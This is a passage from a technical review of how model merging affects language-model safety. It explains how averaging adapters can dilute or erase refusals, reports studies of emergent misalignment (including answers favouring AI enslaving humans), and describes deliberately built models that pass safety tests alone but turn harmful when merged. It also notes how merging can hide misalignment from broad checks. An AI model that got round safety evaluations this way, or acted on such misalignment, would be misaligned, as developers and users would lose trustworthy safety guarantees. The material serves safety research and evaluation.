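The two wanted products, B₁A₁ and B₂A₂, now have half their proper weight, and the result also contains the unwanted products B₁A₂ and B₂A₁. With four adapters there are sixteen products, and twelve of them mix one adapter's B with another's A.

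According to *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026), existing methods for federated learning, in which several parties train on their own data and a server combines the results, average the factors in this way. The paper calls the mixed products "chimeric" because B₁ and A₂ come from different training data and their product matches no adapter that any party could have trained. *LoRA Merging with SVD* finds that these cross terms lower performance, and that multiplying each adapter's factors together before merging avoids them.

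Merging can be unsafe because the mixed products can be large even when both adapters are harmless. For a single weight, B and A are ordinary numbers. If one adapter has B = 2 and A = 0.1, and the other has B = 0.1 and A = 2, both add 0.2 to the weight, so they have the same effect. Averaging the factors gives 1.05 × 1.05, or about 1.10, which is more than five times the change tested in either adapter. If instead one adapter has B = A = 1 and the other has B = A = −1, both add 1, but the averaged factors are both 0 and the merged update vanishes. If that change made the model refuse, averaging would remove it even though both adapters had it.

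This can happen because an adapter's factors aren't unique. *Unraveling LoRA Interference* (2025) points out that multiplying B by any non-zero number and dividing A by the same number leaves their product unchanged. The linear-score result doesn't guarantee safety here, because a merge of this kind generally isn't on the line between the two experts. The mistake is easy to fix, and an engineer can check for it by reading the merging code.

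### Updates at right angles can still interact

Two experts can interfere even if their updates are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, so that uᵀv = 0. Checking orthogonality takes only the weight files, but interference depends on the cross term uᵀHv, and the Hessian H can connect weights that have nothing else in common. In the example s = 1 − 6ab, the two experts could change entirely different weights, which makes their updates orthogonal, and their average would still fail.

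A simple example is a network unit that outputs its input z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. On some harmful prompt, z is −1 in the base model. Experts A and B each change a different incoming weight, and each change raises z by 0.6. With either expert alone, z is −0.4, so the unit still outputs 0 and the reply is unchanged. With both, z is 0.2 and the unit is active. If its output pushes the model towards answering, a refusal may turn into an answer.

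Updates can interact even without units like this. A signal passing through two layers is multiplied by a weight in the first and then by a weight in the second. If both weights start at 1, and one expert adds p to the first while another adds q to the second, the combined model multiplies the signal by (1 + p)(1 + q) = 1 + p + q + pq. The pq is a cross term between the two updates, which are orthogonal because they change different weights.

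Interference between merged adapters also depends on the prompt. *Unraveling LoRA Interference* writes the output of a merged layer as the first expert's output plus B₂A₂h, where h is the activations (the numbers arriving from the layer below). The interference is this second term, which depends on h, but a comparison of the two adapters' weights doesn't include h. When the prompt is a harmful request, h may be unlike any activations the second adapter was trained on. If the second expert was trained only on mathematics problems, its training didn't penalise a large B₂A₂h on harmful requests.

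Experiments also show that orthogonality isn't enough. Ji and colleagues made experts by changing weights at random and keeping the changes that improved a task. In a model with so many weights, random changes are nearly always close to orthogonal. Yet when they averaged the best expert for one task with the best for another, the merged model did worse than the base model on at least one of the two tasks in 57.9% of 525 trials. This figure overstates the role of interactions, because some experts probably harmed the other task even before merging. A more careful procedure, which screened experts on both tasks and kept the base model if no merge passed validation, still made a task worse in 17.1% of trials.

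Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, forced the outputs of image-generation adapters to be strictly orthogonal within each layer and merged every pair of 30 concepts. This separated the concepts no better than a plain sum did. In a study with five participants, people preferred the plain sum in 81.3% of cases, mostly because the orthogonal method lowered image quality. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) reports that some combinations of tasks collapse under every merging method. Collapse correlated strongly with incompatibility between the models' internal representations, but barely with measures of conflict between their weights.

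Orthogonality seems to help on average. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) finds that merged accuracy rises as adapters become more orthogonal, and *LoRI* (2025) describes the interference left between nearly orthogonal adapters as "small but non-negligible" and typically minor. These results are less reassuring for safety than for accuracy, because a small interaction on a few prompts may be enough to violate a 99% safety requirement.

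### Knowledge from one expert, willingness from another

A merge can also become dangerous because it works exactly as intended. To give real help with a harmful request, a model needs the relevant knowledge and has to be willing to answer. Suppose k is the share of harmful chemistry requests that a model could answer competently, and w is the share that it would agree to answer. If the two are independent, the harmful-response rate is k × w. Made-up figures show what can happen:

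| Model | Knowledge k | Willingness w | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Chemistry expert | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Very obliging chat expert | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Merge that keeps both changes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

Both experts would pass a test that allowed harmful responses to 10% of requests. The chemistry expert passes because it nearly always refuses, and the chat expert passes because its answers are mostly useless. The merged model gives harmful responses to more than half of requests. Adding each expert's change in this rate to the base model's rate would predict only 0.10, so the interaction contrast is 0.44. If averaging the experts moved both quantities only halfway, to 0.5 and 0.325, the rate would still be about 0.16, nearly three times the worse expert's rate.

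This is another cross term, since a product of two quantities is the simplest function that has one. Here, though, the merge has worked correctly and preserved both the knowledge and the willingness. A better merging method, one that preserves more of what each expert can do, would make the result more dangerous.

Joint conditions are also easier to catch than most interactions, because the right test can detect each half separately. Measuring the chat expert's refusal rate would show that it refuses only 40% of the harmful requests, but a judge that counts only replies with harmful content would miss this. A test of hazardous chemistry knowledge would show that the first expert is safe only as long as it keeps refusing. Evaluators who record knowledge and willingness separately could therefore roughly predict how the merged model will behave, which they could not do from the rate of harmful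 replies alone.

### Protections that a merge weakens or outweighs

In the cases so far, the base model was safe and the experts put its safety at risk. Sometimes the protection comes from an expert instead. For example, a company might take a base model that answers certain harmful requests, fine-tune it to refuse them, and merge the result with experts for other jobs.

Suppose the base model scores −0.4 and the protective expert adds 1.0, giving it a score of 0.6. The other experts don't affect the score. Averaging the protective expert with one of them gives −0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1, which passes. With two others the score is about −0.07, and with three it is −0.15, so both of these averages fail. They fail because averaging dilutes the protective update, even though none of the other experts conflicts with it.

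This doesn't contradict the linear-score result, because the other experts score −0.4 and would have failed the refusal test on their own. It can still count as a feature interaction, because the protective expert has to refuse, the mathematics expert has to solve problems, and the merged model is supposed to do both.

Dilution and erosion require opposite changes to the mixing weights. Lower mixing weights preserve the base model's margin, but they also weaken any protection that an expert has added. In this example, adding the protective task vector at full weight would keep the score at 0.6. But if the other experts each lowered the score a little, adding them at full weight would cause erosion again. A developer who tunes the mixing weights only for performance on ordinary tasks could cause either problem.

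A larger update can also outweigh a protective one. Suppose a refusal depends on one weight staying above its base value. The protective expert moves the weight by +0.2, and a coding expert moves it by −0.5. The average moves it by −0.15 and the full-weight sum by −0.3, so both merges lose the refusal. TIES is worse here because it discards the protective change and moves the weight by −0.5.

The lengths of the task vectors alone don't show which expert is dominant. *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging* (2026) proves that updates of equal length need not change the loss on a task equally, because a network can be far more sensitive in some directions than in others. A short update in a sensitive direction may therefore change the loss more than a much longer update in a less sensitive one.

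### When task vectors leave each other alone

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues stated precisely what it would take for experts not to interfere. Let Dᵢ be the set of inputs that belong to task i, and suppose that these sets don't overlap. A model has weight disentanglement if, for the mixing weights in question, two things are true:

- On any input in Dᵢ, the merged model gives the same output as expert i's task vector alone at the same mixing weight.
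- On any input outside all the sets, the merged model gives the same output as the base model.

The outputs need not be linear in the weights. Each task vector can change the outputs in arbitrarily complicated ways, as long as it changes them only for inputs from its own task.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues defined a disentanglement error to measure how far a model falls short of disentanglement. For two image classifiers, it is the share of task 1's images on which the merge and expert 1 give different labels, plus the corresponding share for task 2 and expert 2. In CLIP, the error was small near the base model and grew when the mixing weights exceeded 1, which fits the general finding that merges work best at modest weights.

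Disentanglement seems to come from pre-training, the first stage of training on general data. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned networks from random starting weights, the smallest experts averaged 48.5% accuracy individually, but adding their task vectors together gave 5.5%, close to the untrained network's 5.3%. They also strengthened disentanglement by fine-tuning the straight-line approximation of the network instead of the network itself, which raised the accuracy of the eight-task merge from 71.4% to 76.5% in the smallest pre-trained network.

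Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, prove that disentanglement holds, in the linear approximation, if different tasks rely on entirely separate internal features, but say this "rarely holds" in practice. When two tasks share a feature, one expert's change to it generally affects the other task. In their account, separate features produce both disentanglement and orthogonal weights. This would explain why orthogonality alone is such an unreliable sign of disentanglement, though they also use orthogonality as a training target. How pre-training produces disentanglement is still unclear. *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (2025) lists the influence of the training data and of the training algorithm as open questions.

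*Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) adds a penalty to the straight-line method during fine-tuning and reports an error consistently close to zero when two experts have equal mixing weights. Like the work on CLIP, this concerns image classifiers.

Full weight disentanglement would be close to ideal for safety. A harmful request belongs to neither a mathematics task nor a translation task, so a merge of those two experts would treat it exactly as the base model does. Additive erosion couldn't occur, because neither expert would have changed the refusal score. An expert violates this condition if it responds differently from the base model to harmful requests outside its task, so testing single experts can reveal some violations. Passing that test doesn't prove that the condition holds, since in the example s = 1 − 6ab each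 expert matched the base model perfectly but their merge did not.

However, the definition doesn't apply to experts whose inputs overlap. A very obliging chat expert is meant to change replies on every subject, including chemistry, so its inputs overlap with those of the chemistry expert. A protective expert's inputs also overlap with those of other experts, because it should refuse dangerous requests on every subject, including medicine and coding.

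The definition of disentanglement covers inputs outside every task, but the usual measurement, disentanglement error, averages only over inputs from the tasks. A mathematics expert and a translation expert could therefore have zero error on mathematics and translation while the merged model answered harmful requests that both experts refused.

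## What merges of ordinary experts have shown

Few researchers have checked whether merging ordinary experts makes a model less safe. A direct test would merge two experts that both pass the same refusal test, then repeat that test on the merged model. It would also include each expert alone at the mixing weight used in the merge, because applying an expert at half strength may change its behaviour even without a second expert. No published study described here does all of this. Most track what happens to a protection that only one parent had, or add a single expert to a model that already refuses.

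### A refusal expert merged with a harm grader

The most complete results come from Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*. They fine-tuned two experts from Gemma-3-1B-IT, a Google chat model with about a billion parameters. One expert learned to grade how harmful medical prompts are, from 0 to 3, using about 9,000 examples from the CARES dataset. The other learned to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, using about 262,000 examples from the WildJailbreak dataset. They merged the two with equal weights under four merging rules. They also trained a second refusal expert on only 9,000 examples, to match the amount of data used for the grader, and merged again.

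The table gives the percentage of prompts that each model graded correctly and the percentage of disguised harmful requests that it refused.

| Model | Correct grades, full data | Refusals, full data | Correct grades, matched data | Refusals, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 0.3 | 28.7 |
| Grading expert | 77.0 | 0.8 | 77.0 | 0.8 |
| Refusal expert | 0.8 | 88.0 | 0.4 | 77.0 |
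| Averaging | 12.7 | 81.1 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 10.5 | 58.8 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 0.4 | 69.2 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 20.0 | 29.2 |

With the full data, every merge kept most of the refusals but lost most of the grading. If both scores varied linearly with the weights, plain averaging would have put each score halfway between the two experts' scores, at 38.9% for grading and 44.4% for refusal. Instead, grading was far below its midpoint and refusal was far above.

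A score of 0.6% probably means that the model hardly ever gave a grade, since guessing among four equally common grades would be right about a quarter of the time. The TIES and DARE merges seem to have refused instead. They also refused more than a quarter of harmless requests, about as many as the refusal expert, while the base model refused 7.1%. If a clinic used the grades to decide which messages a person should read first, losing the grades would be a safety failure even though the model had become more cautious.

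The two task vectors were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011 (0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction), so the experts' updates did not oppose each other overall. But the refusal expert's update was four to five times as long as the other's in every layer, and its direction prevailed in 73.5% of the cases where the two updates would move a weight in opposite directions. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the loss of grading to this difference in length.

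That explanation fits TIES, which favours large changes, better than it fits plain averaging, which halves both updates whatever their lengths. The study has no test of the grading expert alone at half strength. If that model also graded only about 13% of prompts correctly, the refusal expert would have had little to do with the loss. Without half-strength results for both experts, nobody can calculate the interaction contrast or separate dilution from interference.

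The researchers also looked for damage in the attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. They searched for the smallest set of the model's 104 heads that could still do each task, and found 76 for grading and 63 for refusal, with 46 in common. Counting how many of these heads survived merging would not have predicted how well the merges graded or how often they refused. Every merge still relied on roughly half to two-thirds of the grading expert's heads, yet none graded well. The full-data DARE merge relied on just 5 of the 17 heads needed only for refusal, yet it refused more than any other merge.

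### What changed when the training data matched

The refusal expert had about 29 times as much training data as the grader, which could by itself explain why refusal dominated. Cutting the refusal expert's data to 9,000 examples reduced the share of its weight changes bigger than 0.002 from 0.10% to 0.002%. Grading still didn't recover under averaging, SLERP or TIES, so the data imbalance can't fully explain the result under those merge rules.

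Merging weakened refusal more this time. The new refusal expert refused 77.0% of the disguised harmful requests, but its merge under DARE refused 29.2%, about the same as the base model's 28.7%. The merge also behaved almost exactly like the base model on harmless requests. It lost nearly everything the refusal training had added, and it graded one prompt in five correctly.

DARE had the highest refusal rate of the four merging rules with the full data and the lowest with the matched data. It is unclear how much of the drop was due to chance, since another random draw might give a different rate.

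The rerun doesn't isolate the effect of the update's length either. Training on less data made the refusal update smaller, but it also made the expert worse at refusing before merging. Choudhary and colleagues point this out and suggest scaling the original task vectors to the same length before merging them.

### Does this count as a feature interaction?

Under the telephone definition, two features interact if each satisfies its own property but their combination doesn't satisfy both. Suppose, for illustration, that the grading expert must grade at least 70% of prompts correctly and the refusal expert must refuse at least 75% of disguised harmful requests. The grading expert and both versions of the refusal expert meet their own thresholds. All four full-data merges meet only the refusal threshold, and all four matched-data merges meet neither, so all eight merges count as interactions.

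But the grading expert refused only 0.8% of the harmful requests, far fewer than the base model. Anyone who had tested it for refusals would have rejected it, so this isn't a case of two experts that refuse harmful requests producing an unsafe merge. The grading expert may not have been dangerous, because it had learned to reply with a grade and may have graded the requests instead of answering them, but a refusal rate can't distinguish a grade from a harmful answer.

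The matched-data result therefore looks more like merging diluted a protective expert than like it eroded a margin that both experts shared. This is still a practical problem, because someone might well merge a harm grader with a refusal expert to get a model that is good at both, and each would have passed the test for its own job.

### Five experts, one of them trained to refuse

Developers often merge more than two experts, most of which have nothing to do with safety. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, merged five adapters at a time, for mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual tasks and safety. They used three sizes of Qwen 3.5 and trained each adapter on 10,000 examples. They then measured how often the merged models refused requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. These are the refusal rates, in per cent,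 when every adapter had trained until its error on held-out examples was lowest:

| Merging rule | 0.8 billion parameters | 2 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 7.0 | 12.5 | 25.5 |
| Task-vector addition | 9.0 | 30.0 | 42.0 |
| TIES | 20.0 | 36.0 | 53.5 |
| DARE with TIES | 19.0 | 37.5 | 53.5 |

At the largest size, TIES kept more than twice as many refusals as averaging. Dilution would explain this, because averaging scales the safety adapter's changes to one-fifth, while TIES can keep a large change at full strength if no other adapter changes the same parameter.

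Longer training widened the gap. At three times the usual length, the TIES merge of the largest models refused 68.5% of requests. At five times the usual length, the averaged merge refused 6.0%. By then the averaged model had also become much worse at mathematics, so some of the missing refusals may have been confused replies rather than harmful answers. The study counted only refusals. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) handles this better by using one set of prompts to measure unsafe replies and another to measure refusals.

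A fifth merging rule, greedy soup, adds one expert at a time and keeps it only if the merged model then scores better on held-out tasks. At the largest size, the resulting model refused 23.0% of requests, slightly fewer than the model made by averaging. Kozodoi and colleagues suspect that the rule sometimes left out the safety adapter because including it lowered accuracy, in which case the automatic search removed the protection without anyone deciding to.

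These figures are good evidence that the merging rule matters, but they can't show how much merging reduced safety. Kozodoi and colleagues don't report how often the safety adapter on its own or the unmodified Qwen models refused, so a refusal rate of 53.5% could be a large drop or no drop.

*MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark, leaves out a different part of the comparison, because its full numeric tables average safety together with four other domains. The researchers trained experts in all five domains for each of eight base models, then divided each merge's score in a domain by the corresponding expert's score. Task-vector addition on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, averages 90.0%. The merge could have kept nine-tenths of every ability, or kept four abilities completely and lost half of its safety score.

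### Reasoning text that training had suppressed

A merge might also bring back behaviour that training had taught a model to avoid. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, sometimes between special tags. Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, studied two adapters for Qwen3-14B that came from a public collection of medical training data. One was trained on medical text and the other on instruction-following examples. Zou mixed them in steps of 20%, with the two weights always summing to one, and told the model not to show any reasoning. Zou then searched the output for the tags and for phrases such as "let's think" and "step by step".

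As the medical adapter's weight rose, the merged model began to show its reasoning despite the instruction not to. Zou saw the same trend with a second set of adapters. Visible reasoning isn't harmful in itself, but the result matters for safety because the merged model stopped following a rule that one parent model followed, and a refusal could fail in the same way.

The paper's headline figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Zou reports that leakage, the share of replies containing reasoning text, was 3 to 15 times as high after merging as with the instruction adapter alone. However, the "merged" model in that ratio is just the medical adapter, since its mixing weights are 1 for medical and 0 for instruction. The ratio shows that the parents behaved differently, which testing each one separately would have revealed. Zou doesn't report leakage rates for the mixtures in between.

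Even the reported trend could have arisen without interference. At a 60:40 mixture, the instruction adapter has only 40% of its original strength, so dilution alone could bring back whatever it suppressed. The medical adapter may also have learned to write reasoning text rather than revived an earlier behaviour, since Zou acknowledges that the training collection may contain such text.

Zou also traced this behaviour to the last six to ten layers of the network. Removing a single direction from the output scores of a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, cut violations of the no-reasoning instruction from over 80% to under 35%. This supports the idea that one direction controls much of the behaviour. The result is only weak evidence about merging, because the model in that experiment was not a mixture of the two medical adapters.

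### Is the base model a safety floor?

An instruction-tuned model is itself an expert, since its developers take a base model that has learned to continue text and train it to follow instructions and avoid harmful replies. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) blended such models with their own base models to correct the overconfidence that this training causes. Many of the blends were more accurate than either original model and less overconfident than the instruction-tuned one.

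Each blend has the form θ₀ + λτ, where λ runs from 0.1 to 0.9. With only one task vector, no second expert can interfere, so the experiment shows how quickly a protection fades as its mixing weight falls. The researchers measured safety with ToxiGen, a hateful-text test on which higher scores are safer. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3-12B scored 86.4 and its base model 43.2. A blend of 90% instruction-tuned weights and 10% base weights scored 58.2, whereas a linear decline would have given 82.1.

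A 10% dilution therefore removed about two-thirds of the safety gain. For Qwen-2.5-7B it removed the whole gain, lowering the score from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below the base model's 60.3. In Gemma, most other abilities declined much more slowly. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the 90% blends scored between 73.8% and 76.2%, depending on the merging rule, compared with 77.1% for the instruction-tuned model and 19.4% for the base.

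In Hu and colleagues' tests, all nine Qwen blends scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the base model on ToxiGen. These results don't support their claim that blending adds no new risk. They argue that the base model is already public and serves as a "safety floor", so any blend is inherently at least as safe as the base model.

The differences are small, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. The nine results are also not independent, because neighbouring blends have very similar weights. The lowest Gemma scores, from the base model and the first five blends, are suspiciously uniform at 43.2 or 43.3. This could happen if the models gave much the same answer to every item and the test couldn't tell them apart. The data are therefore too weak to show that blending made Qwen more toxic than its base model, but they give no reason to believe the claim that this can't happen.

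The other safety test, WMDP, measures hazardous knowledge, so a lower score is safer. All nine Gemma blends scored between 57.2 and 58.8, above both the base model (56.2) and the instruction-tuned model (56.4). The most knowledgeable Qwen blend scored 62.5, compared with 60.8 and 58.4 for its parents. These differences are small too, but they fit the paper's main finding that blends can be more accurate than either parent. A method that improves a model's general answers may also improve its answers about dangerous subjects.

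The idea of a floor has a more basic problem. A base model may contain dangerous knowledge but be poor at following requests for it. A blend can have most of the instruction-tuned model's ability to follow requests but much less of its restraint, as the 90% Gemma blend seems to. Testing whether such a blend is at least as safe as its base would require giving both models harmful requests and comparing their replies, which ToxiGen and WMDP don't do.

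### Adding ordinary skills to a model that already refuses

Developers commonly start with a chat model that already refuses harmful requests and add a skill. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged a harmless mathematics adapter into three such models, using four merging rules and five mixing weights, and tested each merged model on 400 harmful requests. A reply counted as harmful only if two automated judges both classified it as harmful.

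The harmful-response rate fell from 20% to as little as 9% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 17% to as little as 7% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers inspected the replies and found that much of the drop came from how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text, so most of it was not a real improvement. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the rate rose from 48% to 51% or more.

The choice of merging rule made little difference here, at most 3.5 percentage points, although it had made a large difference when Kozodoi and colleagues merged five adapters. This is roughly what one would expect, because with only one task vector there are no sign conflicts between experts for TIES to resolve. Having only one task vector also means the results can't reveal an interaction between experts.

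Merges of ordinary experts show that harmless training can reduce a model's safety margin. When Ma and colleagues merged Qwen with an adapter trained on Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, the harmful-response rate rose from 20% to 28%. Merging in a second adapter with a similar effect might cause additive erosion, where the losses in safety add up, but the study didn't test this.

Merges of ordinary experts may also inherit a weakness from their base model. Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* that merges of individually aligned models were open to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), and attributed this to their shared base model. If each expert already had the same weakness, testing the experts with those prompts would have revealed it, so this isn't a feature interaction.

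### When one parent was already misaligned

Much of the concern about merging and safety goes back to *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* by Hammoud and colleagues (2024). As Choudhary and colleagues summarise it, merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can compromise the safety of the result. Hammoud and colleagues used an automated safety classifier to judge replies to a fixed set of prompts, and repaired their merges with synthetic safety data, according to Ma and colleagues.

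The 2024 result was an important warning to people who merged public models without checking them, and it is a good reason to test every expert. But the misaligned parent would have failed a safety test on its own, so the result isn't a feature interaction and doesn't show what to expect when every expert has passed.

Later work uses merging to repair unsafe experts. *SafeMERGE* (2025) reports that merging only selected layers consistently restored the safety of fine-tuned models while keeping them useful. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) finds that adding an alignment task vector made medical and financial experts substantially safer with little or no loss of expertise. Merging can therefore make a model more or less safe, and a developer who includes a protective expert at a suitable weight may get a safer model than they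 started with.

### How little evidence there is

None of these studies shows two ordinary experts that each passed a refusal test and then failed it when merged. The Gemma experiment comes closest, but its grading expert did not refuse harmful requests. The five-adapter merges lack results for the individual adapters, and the blends of base and instruction-tuned models involve only one task vector. Zou's adapters lost control over visible reasoning, not over harmful requests.

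Models that pass separate safety tests can still produce an unsafe merge. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports that deliberately constructed models scored close to the unmodified originals when tested alone, but their merges had harmful-response rates of 71.9–85.4%, against 1.9–24.0% for merges of the originals. This result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a pair by accident.

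The merges of unmodified originals in that study were about as safe as their parents, so accidental failures on plainly harmful requests may well be uncommon. That is a guess from a few experiments, mostly on models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. There is even less evidence about merges of many experts, long conversations, or harmful abilities that appear only after merging. Song and Zheng note that methods for evaluating skills that a merged model has but its parents lack "remain poorly developed".

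Some of the missing work would be fairly easy because it requires no new training. He et al. released all 40 of their experts, half of them fine-tuned from four instruction-tuned models. Excluding safety experts, each of those four models has experts in four domains, which makes six pairs per model and 24 in all. Someone could measure the refusals of each base model, each expert at full and half strength, and each merged pair.

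## Which behaviours survive when parents differ

Fine-tuning can produce behaviour that nobody trained for. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) examines how merging affects such behaviour. It compares merges in which both parents had the behaviour, only one did, or neither had much of it.

### Emergent misalignment

Most of their experiments concern emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour in a model fine-tuned only on narrow harmful data. In the original case, described in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and didn't warn of it. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of harmless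 questions unrelated to code, including answers in favour of AI enslaving humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

These models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a refusal test could miss the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible. Zhou and Rodolà chose public adapters that show emergent misalignment, so their results show how merging affects it, not how often it occurs.

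### Measuring what a merge keeps

The experiment used two adapters for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and two for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each model, one adapter was trained on bad medical advice and the other on risky financial advice. The broad measure was the rate of misaligned answers to eight general questions, on subjects like boredom, ruling the world and making a quick buck. The narrow measure used the same questions adapted to the adapter's own field, so that, for example, a doctor or financial adviser wants to make a quick buck. A language model judged the replies, and the rates include only coherent ones, so a merge couldn't look safer just by producing nonsense.

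Retention is the share of a behaviour that remains after merging:

retention = (merged model's score − base model's score) / (original adapter's score − base model's score)

Subtracting the base model's score matters for tests that a model can partly pass by guessing, but it doesn't change the misalignment results, because both base models scored zero.

To vary the strength of the merge, Zhou and Rodolà combined the adapter's update ΔW₁ with a partner's update ΔW₂:

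ΔW(λ) = (1 − λ)ΔW₁ + λΔW₂

The partner's mixing weight is λ, so at λ = 0.4 the original adapter keeps 60% of its strength. They first rescaled the partner in each part of the network to the same length as the adapter, because otherwise the same λ would have a larger effect for a longer update.

### When both adapters are misaligned

The medical and financial adapters learned different narrow harms but share the broad one. This table gives the percentage of broad misalignment that the medical adapter's merges kept with a misaligned partner and with a benign one:

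| Base model and partner | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89 | 91 | 83 | 96 |
| Qwen, benign partner | 78 | 62 | 37 | 10 |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92 | 86 | 88 | 83 |
| Llama, benign partner | 77 | 45 | 19 | 5 |

When both parents were misaligned, the merged model's misalignment rate was 83% to 96% of the parents' weighted average at every mixing weight tested, up to λ = 0.6. Much less misalignment survived when the partner was benign. At λ = 0.4, the misaligned adapter had 60% of its original strength, but the merged model kept only 10% of the adapter's original misalignment rate in Qwen and 5% in Llama. At an equal mix, 1% or less remained.

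A likely reason is that different harmful datasets teach a model much the same thing. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) finds that four unrelated harmful domains share one small set of internal directions, which exists in the model before fine-tuning. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* reports that removing a direction found in one misaligned Qwen model also reduced misalignment in models trained on other datasets. If both adapters push the model in the same direction, averaging them preserves nearly all of that push.

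So a developer can't rely on a difference in subject to dilute a bad medical adapter when merging it with a financial one. As with the merges by Hammoud and colleagues, testing the parents would have revealed the problem, so this isn't a feature interaction.

### When only one adapter is misaligned

Merging with a benign partner weakened both broad misalignment and narrow harm, but broad misalignment declined faster. For Qwen's medical adapter, the gap between the shares of each that survived grew from 8 percentage points at λ = 0.1 to 27 points at λ = 0.4, where the merge kept 10% of the broad misalignment and 37% of the narrow harm. Across four adapters and seven mixing weights, the merge kept a significantly larger share of the narrow harm than of the broad misalignment in 22 of 28 settings, and a significantly smaller share in none. Most of the other six settings were at the ends of the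 range of weights, where merging had either hardly changed the behaviour or nearly removed it.

The result held up well when Zhou and Rodolà varied the experiment. With a mathematics adapter and a retrieval adapter as partners for the Llama models, the gap was significant in 22 of 28 further settings. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), identical replies can get quite different misalignment rates under different judges or cutoffs. But when Zhou and Rodolà changed the judge's cutoffs, the number of significant settings in the main experiment stayed between 19 and 22, and the gap never reversed.

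They then merged without rescaling the partner, as most developers would. With the mathematics adapter, the gap was significant at all five mixing weights they tried. The retrieval adapter removed both kinds of misalignment even at λ = 0.1, so a strongly aligned partner can sometimes solve the problem completely.

Still, 22 of 28 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 28 settings come from just four adapters and neighbouring mixing weights give similar models. When the partner was a random update, the gap was 29 points for Qwen's medical adapter but only 1 point for its financial adapter. No replication or published reply seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

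The gap between narrow and broad retention doesn't require interference between experts, because Zhou and Rodolà saw the same tendency when they scaled down a single adapter. They attribute it to redundancy, meaning that an adapter can lose more of its weight changes before the narrow behaviour disappears than before the broad one does. To test this, they kept random subsets of each medical or financial adapter's changes. Narrow retention was higher than broad in all 30 comparisons. With 60% of the changes kept, about 30% of the narrow harm survived in Qwen and 20% in Llama, while broad misalignment never exceeded about 10%.

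A simpler explanation may be that an adapter creates one general tendency to misbehave, which questions close to its training data trigger more easily. If medical questions trigger it at 30% of the adapter's strength and general questions at 80%, a merge at λ = 0.4 would misbehave only on the medical questions. Consistent with this, Betley and colleagues found more misalignment when questions resembled the training data. The experiments don't clearly separate this explanation from redundancy, but under both, harm in the adapter's own field is the last to disappear as λ falls.

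### How a merge can pass a broad check

Consider a hypothetical medical adapter that gives misaligned answers to 30% of general questions and 40% of medical ones. With the retention measured for Qwen at λ = 0.4, the merged model's rates would be 3% and about 15%. An evaluator who allows up to 5% on general questions would pass the merged model despite its higher rate on medical questions.

Testing the adapter before merging would have exposed its broad misalignment, which was easy to see at that stage. Merging can mask a problem like this as well as create new ones through feature interactions, which is a reason to test both the parts and the merged model. The case for testing the parts is especially strong when someone has combined a suspicious adapter with several benign ones and checks only the result.

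Diluting the training data instead of the weights can mask misalignment too. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when it was asked the same questions and told to format its answers as Python strings. The broad misalignment had survived in that model, but it showed up only when the prompt resembled the training data.

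Merging might leave similar triggers, but this would need its own test because averaging weights is a different operation from mixing data. A low score on the standard questions is only weak evidence of safety, since *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* finds that lengthening the test prompts substantially changes the measured rate of misalignment.

### Merging rules and large weight changes

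Zhou and Rodolà also compared merging rules using the same ingredients. The table shows the percentage of broad and narrow misalignment retained at λ = 0.2. Magnitude pruning keeps only an update's largest entries.

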